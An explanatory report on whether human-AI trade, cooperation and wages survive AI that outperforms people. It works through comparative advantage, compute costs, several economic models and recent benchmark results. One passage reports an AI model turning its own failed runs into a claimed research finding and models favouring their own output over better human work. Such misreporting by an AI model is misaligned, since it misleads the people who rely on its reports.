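# Whether human-AI cooperation survives once machines outperform humans on all cognitive tasks

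## What cooperation rests on when one partner is better at everything

Human-AI cooperation covers the ways people and AI systems work together, trade with one another and live side by side. Most of it today rests on the two having different strengths. An AI system reads a thousand pages in a minute or drafts a program overnight, and a person decides what the program is for, notices that one of the pages is out of date, or calls the client. If AI systems came to do every cognitive task better than any person, that division of strengths would disappear. The question is what cooperation, if any, would remain.

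A party that is worse than its partner at everything can still have something worth selling. This result goes back to David Ricardo in 1817, and people often cite it to calm fears about AI. The result is sound, but it concerns trade, which is only one of the things people mean by cooperation, and it settles less even about trade than its popularity suggests.

### Three things called cooperation

Two parties may cooperate by working on the same task, as when a doctor and a diagnostic program read the same X-ray. This is worth doing only if the doctor adds something to what the program would produce alone. Economists speak of complementarity when having more of one input, or one partner, makes the other more productive. A doctor who knows the patient's history may well make the program's reading more useful. If the program also has the history and weighs it better, the doctor may add nothing,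 or may change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Exchanging goods and services doesn't require a common task. A person can sell reports to an AI system and buy designs from it without ever working alongside it. The seller doesn't even have to be good at reports by the buyer's standards. Exchange depends on a weaker and odder condition, which the next part of this section works out in numbers.

The third relation is mutual restraint, in which the parties leave one another's lives and property alone. Two farmers who never trade or work together still cooperate in this sense, so long as neither takes the other's sheep. Exchange depends on restraint, since a seller who cannot refuse is not really selling, but restraint can exist without exchange. A person could therefore be useless to an AI system as a colleague and supplier and still be left alone, while a person with plenty to sell could lose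 everything to a buyer who preferred not to pay. Arguments about AI often conflate these relations, usually by concluding that people would be safe and comfortable because trade would remain profitable.

### Comparative advantage, with numbers

An essay on the economics site Econlib introduces Ricardo's idea through the cottage weavers of Lancashire around 1800. A master weaver does everything faster and better than the apprentice, but still leaves the bobbin winding to the apprentice because every hour of winding is an hour away from the loom. The master has an absolute advantage in both weaving and winding, which means producing more than the apprentice from the same input, here an hour of work. The opportunity cost of winding is the best alternative use of that time, which for the master is weaving cloth. The apprentice gives up much less cloth by winding and so has a comparative advantage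 in it, which is the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even when one is worse at it in absolute terms.

The same can happen with an AI and a person who both write reports and make designs. Suppose the AI can write 100 reports or make 50 designs in an hour, and the person can write 4 reports or make 1 design. The last row of the table changes one of the person's figures, for a reason explained below.

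| | Reports in an hour | Designs in an hour | Opportunity cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 1/2 design |
| Person | 4 | 1 | 1/4 design |
| Person, changed figures | 2 | 1 | 1/2 design |

The AI is 25 times as productive as the person at reports and 50 times as productive at designs. But the AI gives up half a design for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a quarter of one. Both are better off if the person trades reports for the AI's designs at any rate between a quarter and half a design per report, provided that each wants what the other offers.

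If the person and the AI trade at a rate of 0.4 designs per report, the person can spend an hour writing 4 reports and exchange them for 1.6 designs, which is 0.6 more than the 1 design they could have made in that hour. The AI could write the 4 reports itself in 2.4 minutes, but it would give up the 2 designs it can make in that time. By trading 1.6 designs for the reports instead, the AI side (whoever directs the system and keeps what it makes, whether an owner or the AI itself) comes out 0.4 of a design ahead. Together they have one more design than they would have had apart, a surplus economists call the gains from trade. It arises because the person gives up only 1 design to write the 4 reports, while the AI would have given up 2.

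At a price of *p* designs per report, each hour the person works gains the person 4*p* − 1 and the AI side 2 − 4*p*. Both gains are positive when *p* is between 1/4 and 1/2, and they add up to 1 at any price.

Now suppose the person can write only 2 reports in an hour, or still make 1 design. The person then gives up half a design for each report, as the AI does. If a report trades for more than half a design, the AI does better to write its own reports, and if it trades for less, the person does better to make designs. At exactly half a design, neither gains from trading. The person's work still adds to the world's output of reports or designs, but only as much as one-fiftieth of an AI would, and trade adds nothing to that.

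Being worse at everything removes comparative advantage only when the gap is proportionally the same for every task. If the person's report-writing declined further, to 1 report an hour, they would again have a comparative advantage, this time in designs, because each design would mean giving up 1 report, compared with 2 for the AI. Read literally, the Econlib essay makes the master weaver twice as fast at every job, including winding. The two weavers would then have identical opportunity costs and gain nothing from the arrangement. For them to gain, the master's lead has to be greater at the loom than at the bobbins.

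Defenders of the argument can fairly say that an exact match of ratios is unlikely in practice. Near-matches are more plausible, though, and they leave little to gain from trade. At 2.1 reports an hour, the person again has a comparative advantage in reports, but the total gain from an hour's trade is only one-twentieth of a design.

### What the theorem leaves open

The first gap is that the gains from trade may be very small. In the favourable version of the example, an hour of human work creates a surplus of one design, which the AI could have made in 72 seconds. If the AI spent more than 72 seconds briefing the person and checking the reports, the trade would not be worth making at any price. Ricardo's reasoning guarantees a surplus before that time is counted, but the surplus can be arbitrarily small.

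Comparative advantage also doesn't determine who gets the surplus. It "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed", according to Econlib's essay, which is on the whole hopeful about human work. The range of 1/4 to 1/2 of a design per report comes from each side's outside option, which is what a party gets if no agreement is reached. The person can spend the hour making 1 design alone, so won't accept less than that for 4 reports. Bargaining power and competition fix the price within the range. The lower limit falls if the person's outside option gets worse. A person who has lost access to the tools or land needed to work alone may have to accept less than a quarter of a design per report, and the trade would still count as mutually beneficial because the alternative had become worse.

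The calculation also assumes that the parties trade at all, with each owner giving up goods only by consent. It includes no reason for a much stronger side to seek that consent if it would lose less by taking the reports than by paying for them.

A fourth assumption is that the AI's time is scarce, as the person's is. An AI's time is limited by compute, the computing capacity needed to run it, which has a price like any other input. The optimism in the Econlib essay depends on this scarcity. According to the essay, AI systems now outperform radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but a radiologist should still talk with the patient because the same compute could be used to read thousands of other scans. This is a valid use of Ricardo's argument, and it would hold even if the AI were also better at talking with patients. But it holds only while other scans are waiting and there is too little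 compute to do both. Those conditions are in some doubt because AI systems are easy to copy.

The report-and-design trade also involves no complementarity. The AI writes 100 reports an hour with or without the person, and the gain comes entirely from reallocating tasks between them. An AI and a person could gain from trade even if they gained nothing from working as a team. They could also make a good team when their opportunity costs were the same, for instance if one caught different kinds of errors from the other. We can therefore learn little about human-AI trade from evidence about human-AI teams.

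### How near the premise is

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable cognitive work people do, given some finite amount of compute. Superintelligence means AI that is better than every human at every cognitive task, including coordinating with others. Neither existed in late 2026, though AI had come much closer over the previous year.

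The clearest measure of how AI compares with humans at paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal. In October 2025 the best of six agents scored 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, including an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

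By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% in July. In November the results accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because for the mid-2026 round the testers also gave the agents more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. Still, a rise from one project in forty to two in five within thirteen months is very fast.

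The automation rate measures absolute advantage, while comparative advantage depends on how uneven the AI's lead is. In its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety found that the models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They could not do some work that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. As long as AI ability is this uneven, opportunity costs differ widely and people have plenty to trade. The results don't show whether the unevenness would persist at a score of 100%. Even when an AI could do a job, it was not necessarily cheaper than a person, since the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, not far below the median human fee.

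Another reason for caution about high scores is that the index leaves out work that involves talking with the client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has tried a test closer to an actual job by giving models its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, with six models and 11 tasks, the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because a manager would have sent back every task. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a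 finding about the models it was studying. Epoch had already dropped one task, making simple charts, because an AI now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt.

The November round had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they favoured their own output over better work by people.

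In such cases, the work left to people is mostly setting the aim, spotting what has gone wrong and supplying taste. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to set up a business that would need only twenty minutes of attention a month. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about forthcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to fill the first issues. He stopped the experiment before any customers paid, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would make it a serious venture. This is joint work in the first of the three senses, and it exists because the model still has gaps in its abilities, which the premise of total superiority assumes are gone.

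Even that premise would not cover everything people do. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI under a narrower definition than the one above, limited to intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and so excludes most actual jobs. "All cognitive tasks" is broader, since persuading a colleague is a cognitive task, but it still leaves out physical work. An AI that knows exactly how to repair a roof still needs a person or a robot to do the repair. Physical work may not stay beyond AI's reach, and Anthropic already reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations for its November models. The premise also leaves out tasks that only a particular person can do. If mourners want to hear from the dead man's daughter, an AI cannot take her place, even if it writes excellent eulogies.

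## How human work is priced when computers can do all of it

Even if AI could do every job, most jobs might not be the best use of it. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) bases a much-debated case for human work on this possibility in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may eventually outperform people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will keep well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

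*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith reposted in 2026, includes a numerical example. Suppose a gigaflop of compute creates $1,000 of value when an AI works as a doctor for an hour, and $2,000 when it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor creates $200 in the same appointment. The AI is five times better with patients, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering. It makes economic sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, whose other uses of the hour are worth far less.

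Smith calls the shortage of compute a "producer-specific constraint", meaning that it limits AI but not people. But both need energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet motor vehicles still replaced them by making better use of urban land and of the labour that went into keeping horses. Smith concedes that AI owners could likewise bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food, though he expects governments to intervene first.

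### Why copying matters

The doctor example holds the amount of compute fixed. If a gigaflop earns $2,000 in engineering and costs much less to produce, people will produce more until the best engineering work is taken and the next gigaflop is available for medicine. Ricardo's theorem takes the supply of each party as given. That assumption fits the master weaver in Econlib's story, who can't turn profits into a second master weaver, but not an AI system, whose owner can buy chips and run another copy.

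In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Steve Newman imagined a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth, and asked why such a ruler would use land, robots and electricity to support people when the same resources could go into chip factories. Smith had suggested that turning energy into compute might stay difficult, citing Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that the world could still keep building factories, if necessary previous-generation ones, and Smith agreed.

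By the end they agreed that there should be plenty of work for people if a natural limit holds back the production of more AIs, or if the law caps the energy that goes to data centres. Redistributing wealth would make jobs less necessary. Without any of these, many people would be impoverished if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman didn't expect a natural limit to hold back production. Smith's 2026 repost suggests a similar view, since it presents the essay as a case for restricting data centres so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need.

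Comparative advantage still exists when an AI can be copied, because a thousand copies give up as many designs for each report they write as one copy does. But copying changes the price at which people sell their work.

### The four-cent hour

The AI in the earlier example writes 100 reports or makes 50 designs in an hour. If anyone can rent it for $1 an hour, a report costs 1 cent and a design costs 2 cents. The person who writes 4 reports in an hour can then earn at most 4 cents for them, because a client can get the same reports from the AI for that amount. Making a design in that hour instead would earn 2 cents, so the person still earns more by writing reports.

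At these prices a report trades for half a design, the highest rate both sides could accept. For an hour's work, the person gets 2 designs instead of the 1 they could have made alone. The person, though the weaker party, therefore receives the entire gain from trade, worth 2 cents, and the AI side gains nothing.

The ceiling rises and falls with the rent. If compute were so scarce that an AI hour cost $1,000, the same four reports would be worth up to $40. Smith's argument depends on rents that high, and he expects them. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the cost of diverting AI from its best use keeps rising without limit, however cheap the hardware becomes. Checking this requires a model of the whole economy that calculates the rent instead of assuming it.

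### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, sets out such a model. The economy produces its output by completing many kinds of work, and for each kind

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *X* is the amount of that work done, *L* the human labour that goes into it, *Q* the compute that goes into it, and α the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the work at all. In the report example, α is 0.04 AI hours for an hour of report-writing and 0.02 for an hour of design.

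Restrepo makes two main assumptions. The first is AGI, meaning that for every kind of work, α eventually becomes finite and settles above zero. This includes physical work, with *Q* standing for a bundle of compute and energy that runs machines. A job that seems to need a human touch has a high but finite α. The second assumption is that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so wages and the price of compute equal what the last unit of each input adds to output.

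Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless it does ever more bottleneck work or the value of an additional unit of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. The quantity of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its price bounded, while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo's candidates include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and, he suspects, academic economics.

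All bottleneck work is eventually automated. To see why, suppose only people produced energy. Their number would limit the supply of this work while compute multiplied everything else, so the value of one more unit of work would rise without limit. But a machine can do that unit with α units of compute, a finite amount. Once the work is worth more than that compute, it is worth moving compute into energy. People may keep working there alongside the machines, but they can't remain the only ones doing the work. The value of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may be left to people.

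When all work is bottleneck work, the whole economy reduces to one line. Compute is now at work in every task, so a person who does a unit of some task frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. One can therefore count human labour as extra compute and add it to the stock. People do the most good in whichever task frees the most compute, and the amount they free there is their compute-equivalent, CEU for short. With constant returns, output is proportional to the pooled total:

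*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ CEU·*H*)

Here *Q* is the total compute, *H* is the number of people with a given skill, Σ means the sum over all skills, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A worker's wage is *A* times the worker's compute-equivalent. For the report writer, that is $1 times 0.04, or four cents, as before.

People doing supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than *A* times their compute-equivalent. If they earned more, automating the work would be profitable. Smith's human doctor could be in this position, keeping the job because the AI is more valuable in other uses, but at a wage too low for the AI's owner to profit from replacing the doctor.

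In this economy, output grows at the same rate as compute, so demand for compute grows only as fast as supply, and the price of a unit settles at *A*. The rising rents Smith described therefore do not appear. Society still gets richer without limit, because its stock of compute keeps growing.

Restrepo also argues that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not imply that AI will specialise in some goods and leave the rest to people. In the original case of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other may not. A large enough country makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. If clients want a billion reports and people can write only a few million, AI has to write the rest, and every report sells at what it costs AI to write one. People still specialise in reports, as comparative advantage predicts, but their market is not protected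 from AI competition.

### From multiplying to adding

A small economy shows what changes when AI can do the last task that only humans could do. Suppose 100 people and a stock of compute produce checked documents, and output is the square root of the product of the amounts of drafting and checking. One unit of compute drafts as much as one person. AI cannot check at first, and once it can, it takes 10 units of compute to check as much as one person.

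While only people can check, compute does all the drafting and output is √(*Q* × *L*). Each extra unit of compute then makes every worker more productive, because each checker has more drafts to work on. Once AI can also check, and there is enough compute to make that worthwhile, output is highest when half of the pooled resources go to each task. Output is then about 0.158 × (*Q* + 10*L*).

| Compute | Who can check | Output | Wage per person | Labour's share of output |
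|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | People, with or without AI | 316 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | People only | 10,000 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | People and AI | 158,000 | 1.58 | 0.1% |

The first formula multiplies human labor and compute, while the second adds them. A thousandfold rise in compute raises the wage from 1.58 to 50 under the first formula but doesn't raise it under the second. In this formal sense, people and AI stop being complements. Drafting and checking are still complements because a document needs both, but compute can now do either.

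The last column comes from counting compute units. A hundred people at 10 units each supply 1,000. When machines also supply 1,000, people provide half of all capacity and receive half of all income. When machines supply 1,000,000, people provide 1,000 of 1,001,000 units, and their share is 0.1%. This drop between the second row and the last doesn't require anyone's wage to fall.

How soon the real economy might get that far depends on how fast compute grows. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI computing capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, and capacity for running AI agents grows 4.6 times. A thousandfold increase would take a little over seven years at the slower rate and about four and a half at the faster one. But the starting point may be well above the table's second row. Restrepo cites estimates of roughly 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's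 computers and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains still have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the computers. That comparison is loose, since α is the compute a machine needs to do a job, which could be far more or far less than a brain uses.

### If the cost of replacing people keeps falling

Restrepo lets α settle at a positive level, but wages would also hold up if α kept falling at the same rate for all work. Suppose an AI hour still rents for $1 but now produces 200 reports, so the value of the person's four reports drops from 4 cents to 2. If the AI has also doubled its output of designs, a design now costs 1 cent, and the person's 2 cents buy 2 designs, as before. In the formula, halving every α doubles *A* and halves the compute-equivalent, so the wage stays the same.

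The wage falls relative to the price of things that AI has not made cheaper. If the rent on a room has not changed, a person who could once pay it by writing reports for a hundred hours now needs two hundred.

Uneven progress is worse for the person, up to a point. If the AI reaches 200 reports an hour but stays at 50 designs, an hour of the person's reports brings in 2 cents. That buys one design, which is no more than the person could have made alone. The person and the AI now have equal opportunity costs, so there are no gains from trade. If the AI's report-writing improves again, the person switches to making designs and still earns one design an hour. So people's wages, measured in goods, cannot fall below what they could produce by themselves, as long as they have what they need to produce it.

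The ceiling on a money wage is the cost of getting AI to do the same work. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks and estimates that it fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Getting 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under eighteen months later. If AI report-writing got cheaper at that pace and nothing else changed, the four-cent hour would be worth about 0.3 cents after a year and 0.02 cents after two.

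There are good reasons not to apply the figure directly to wages. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), explains that the five benchmarks cover mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. Even among these, the rate ranges from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for mathematics. Costs also fall more slowly over time, at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given level of performance and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. In a comment under their summary, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall reflects AI companies selling at a loss, which would be weak evidence about the resources the work consumes.

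Other methods give slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which adjusts list prices for capability, speed and other features, estimates a fall of 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token (the unit of text in which AI companies charge) falls about 52% a year. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models raised the number of tokens used faster than tokens got cheaper.

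The relevant cost for α is that of doing the same job to the same standard. Roodman and Bye measure this cost, but only for exam questions and puzzles. Zhu's price per task is closer to what an employer pays, but the tasks people give to AI have also changed over time. The ceiling on pay seems to be dropping fast for work that resembles a benchmark, but nobody has yet measured it for whole jobs.

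### Whether workers come out ahead

In Restrepo's model, the total wage bill after AGI is at least as high as it was before, which is a stronger claim than that wages stay above zero. His argument applies the report writer's wage floor to the whole workforce. He imagines sending a small but representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they would produce as people did before AGI and earn the old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what the group had been adding to it, which is the new wages. Competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so the move cannot raise total output, and the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

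The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If production also takes land, the people in the zone must outbid data centres for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds that wages and the returns to land, taken together, would still rise, though people who own no land might not share in that gain.

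Whether AGI raises wages also depends on the starting point. The "pre-AGI economy" in the proof has no compute, like the first row of the table, so the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.58. But workers who already work with a great deal of compute, and who alone can do the last task, are in the third row, and AGI cuts their wage from 50 to 1.58. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo. They accept that going from no automation to full automation could benefit workers, but consider it unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that AI owners with great wealth and political power would keep paying workers what they add to output.

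How abruptly the wage falls depends on whether the transition is limited by compute or by algorithms, a distinction Restrepo draws. If AI had been able to check documents all along and lacked only the compute, the wage in the table would have risen to 1.58 and stayed there, without ever reaching 50. If compute accumulates while the algorithms lag, the last people with a scarce skill earn a large premium and lose it on the day the algorithm works. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two that varies by field.

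They also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Much of the recent growth in computing capacity has come from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. If efficiency stopped improving, each doubling of compute would cost twice as much as the last, and investment might stop well before machines displaced people. In the table's economy, if the stock of compute never passed 1,000 units, people would do all the checking and receive half of the income, even though AI could do the job. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already perform, in which people stayed cheaper for decades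 even with costs halving every year.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. According to estimates the paper reproduces, they improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. Much of the growth in effective compute has therefore been a fall in α, which doesn't require new data centres.

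The plus sign in *X* = *L* + *Q*/α is also open to doubt. Thompson and colleagues point out that compute is not a perfect substitute for people in every task, and give professional athletes as an example. Adding the two terms also assumes that slower human work is just a smaller quantity of the same thing. Newman had objected to this in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, observing that most jobs use up some valuable input. Few patients would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and adding more human surgeons would not make up the difference. Few firms would have a person drive a delivery van once AI drove more safely. Where a worker's errors can harm a patient or damage a van or its cargo, the work may be worth less than its compute equivalent suggests, possibly less than nothing. A commenter on Newman's post replied that AI time may be too expensive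 to use on such jobs. That is true if compute is scarce, but otherwise the reply assumes the point in dispute.

### Wages on the way there

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, arrive at the same additive economy in a different way and study the transition to it in much more detail. They rank all tasks by the compute a machine would need to perform them. Either capital or labour can do the tasks below a certain frontier, which moves up the ranking as technology improves, but only labour can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one limits how much the others can add to output.

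Their main finding for a fixed stock of capital is that labour can lose its scarcity long before machines can do everything. This happens once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds capital's share of the combined total of capital and labour. The threshold is half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, and ten-elevenths if there is ten times as much. Past that point, there are too few tasks that only humans can do to occupy everyone, so some people go back to work that machines also do, and all wages drop to the machine's rate. Output is then *A*(*K* + *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour.

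Wages on this path rise and then fall. Early automation makes the economy more productive and concentrates people on tasks that only they can do, but later automation crowds them into too few of these tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are strong complements, the wage climbs steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks. It starts to fall shortly afterwards, and has dropped by around 85% by the time machines can do ten-elevenths of them.

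Smith cites this model in support, and reads it as showing that wages collapse suddenly, but only partially, when machines take over the last task. That happens if capital has kept pace with automation throughout. If it hasn't, wages drop earlier. Capital matters because saving and investment add machines to the tasks already automated, which makes the remaining human work more valuable again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) draws the lesson that wages may decline if automation goes too quickly, even if full automation never comes.

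Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- With business as usual, the hardest tasks form a long tail without end, machines take over a constant fraction of what is left each year, and output and wages both rise forever.
- Their baseline AGI scenario puts a limit on how hard human tasks can be and reaches full automation in 20 years. Wages collapse as it approaches.
- An aggressive version gets there in five years, with the same end for wages. Growth in the AGI scenarios is about ten times as fast as under business as usual.
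- In the fourth, AI rapidly automates a large block of work and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover and rise with output once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The fourth scenario looks closest to what would happen if AI could do everything done at a computer while much other work still required humans. It is also the scenario in which people who lose their wages eventually regain them, though the model doesn't cover how they would support themselves in the meantime.

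Korinek and Suh's "collapse" and Restrepo's "higher than before" describe nearly the same wage curve from different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is *A* when no task is automated, rises as some tasks are automated, and falls back to *A* when all of them are. They compare the final wage with the peak, while Restrepo compares it with the wage before automation. Restrepo's workers end up earning somewhat more than they did at the start because, in his model, some human tasks are harder for AI than others, and people can specialise in those. Korinek and Suh assume that a machine is equally good at every task it can do, which removes the differences in opportunity cost that trade depends on.

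Workers fare worse in both models once something other than compute and labour is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor such as minerals, it holds back growth until the economy stagnates and wages collapse. Automating research instead raises the returns to every factor, including wages. They also find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

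## When the gains from trade are too small to support people

The person who writes reports for 4 cents an hour gains from trade, but earns only 32 cents in an eight-hour day. If staying alive costs $2 a day, the subsistence wage (the lowest wage a person can live on) is 25 cents an hour, and the report writer earns less than a sixth of that. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will buy a day's food. Hundreds of millions of people who work and trade today are undernourished.

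Exchange can also stop because dealing with the person costs the AI side more than the work is worth. This differs from low pay, since a government could top up a 4-cent wage and the client would still want the reports. If a job costs more to arrange than it saves, nobody will offer it, even to a person who would do it for nothing.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, argues that AGI could plausibly push human wages below subsistence. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

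*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*L* is the number of workers, *K* the stock of machines and buildings, and *A* the level of technology. *W* is land, which stands here for everything that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each equals its input's share of income. The wage is the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker adds, which equals *aY*/*L*.

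Because AGI can do any job, Barnett counts each AI worker as an addition to *L*. At first, AI workers may multiply much faster than the things they work with. He notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. If labour earns 60% of income and *L* grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by 60%.

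This shortage doesn't have to last, because AI workers can also build railways and factories. If *K* grows as fast as *L*, only land remains fixed, and the wage falls much more slowly. The table shows how much of the wage remains if technology doesn't improve.

| Land's share of income | Wage after *L* and *K* grow 1,000-fold | Wage after they grow 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% of the old wage | 50% |
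| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 13% | 1.6% |

In the top row, a 41% improvement in technology would make up for a thousandfold increase in workers and machines. Barnett accepts that such progress could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it can continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each further increase in AI workers lowers wages.

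Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died, labour became scarcer, and pay recovered. With AI in the labour force, that limit no longer protects people, because AI workers can keep multiplying until the wage only just covers the energy an AI needs. Barnett expects this to be less than a human needs for the same work. Even an AI on hardware no more efficient than a brain would get more done with the same energy, since it wouldn't tire or lose concentration.

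The table measures pay in output of every kind, and pay measured in land falls much further. In Barnett's formula, the ratio of the wage to the rent on land depends only on the number of workers per hectare. With a thousand times as many workers, an hour's pay rents one-thousandth as much land, however good the technology, because better technology raises wages and rents together. People could still eat if farms needed far less land to feed them. But the fall in pay measured in land weakens the previous section's reassurance that wages cannot fall below what people could produce for themselves, because people who can't afford a field can't fall back on growing their own food.

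Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He considers the first figure somewhat low, but doesn't go higher because technology may keep human work productive for a while, regulation may protect it, some customers may prefer people, and firms may be slow to trust AI with management.

These forecasts are about wages. Barnett is broadly optimistic about welfare, since people can also live on investments, government payments and charity. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. It concedes that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might starve, but describes the risk as small for citizens of rich democracies. Their safety would then depend on what they own or are given, rather than on demand for their work.

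### What has to stay scarce

Restrepo claims that the total wage bill ends up at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Barnett, but the proof holds only if land is not scarce. Like Restrepo, Autor and Kausik (2026) assume in *Resolving the automation paradox* that doubling every input doubles output. They find that a fall in labour's share of income is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

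Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the immigrants have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their earlier level after investors build enough equipment for the larger workforce. If the immigrants have a different mix, natives as a group gain from trading with them. Neither result holds when everyone has to share a fixed amount of land.

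Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that people in a single occupation can't earn a decent wage if a robot can do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour, but that the same isn't automatically true of a whole economy. If robots take over one trade, the price of its product drops. If they take over every trade, a kilowatt-hour can produce many valuable things, so it becomes expensive, and a person who can replace it earns accordingly. In his account, wages reliably fall only if there are both diminishing returns to adding workers and machines and AI that is a very close substitute for people. Barnett replied in the comments that these were almost exactly his own conditions. He finds them plausible, while Trammell takes no position on how likely they are.

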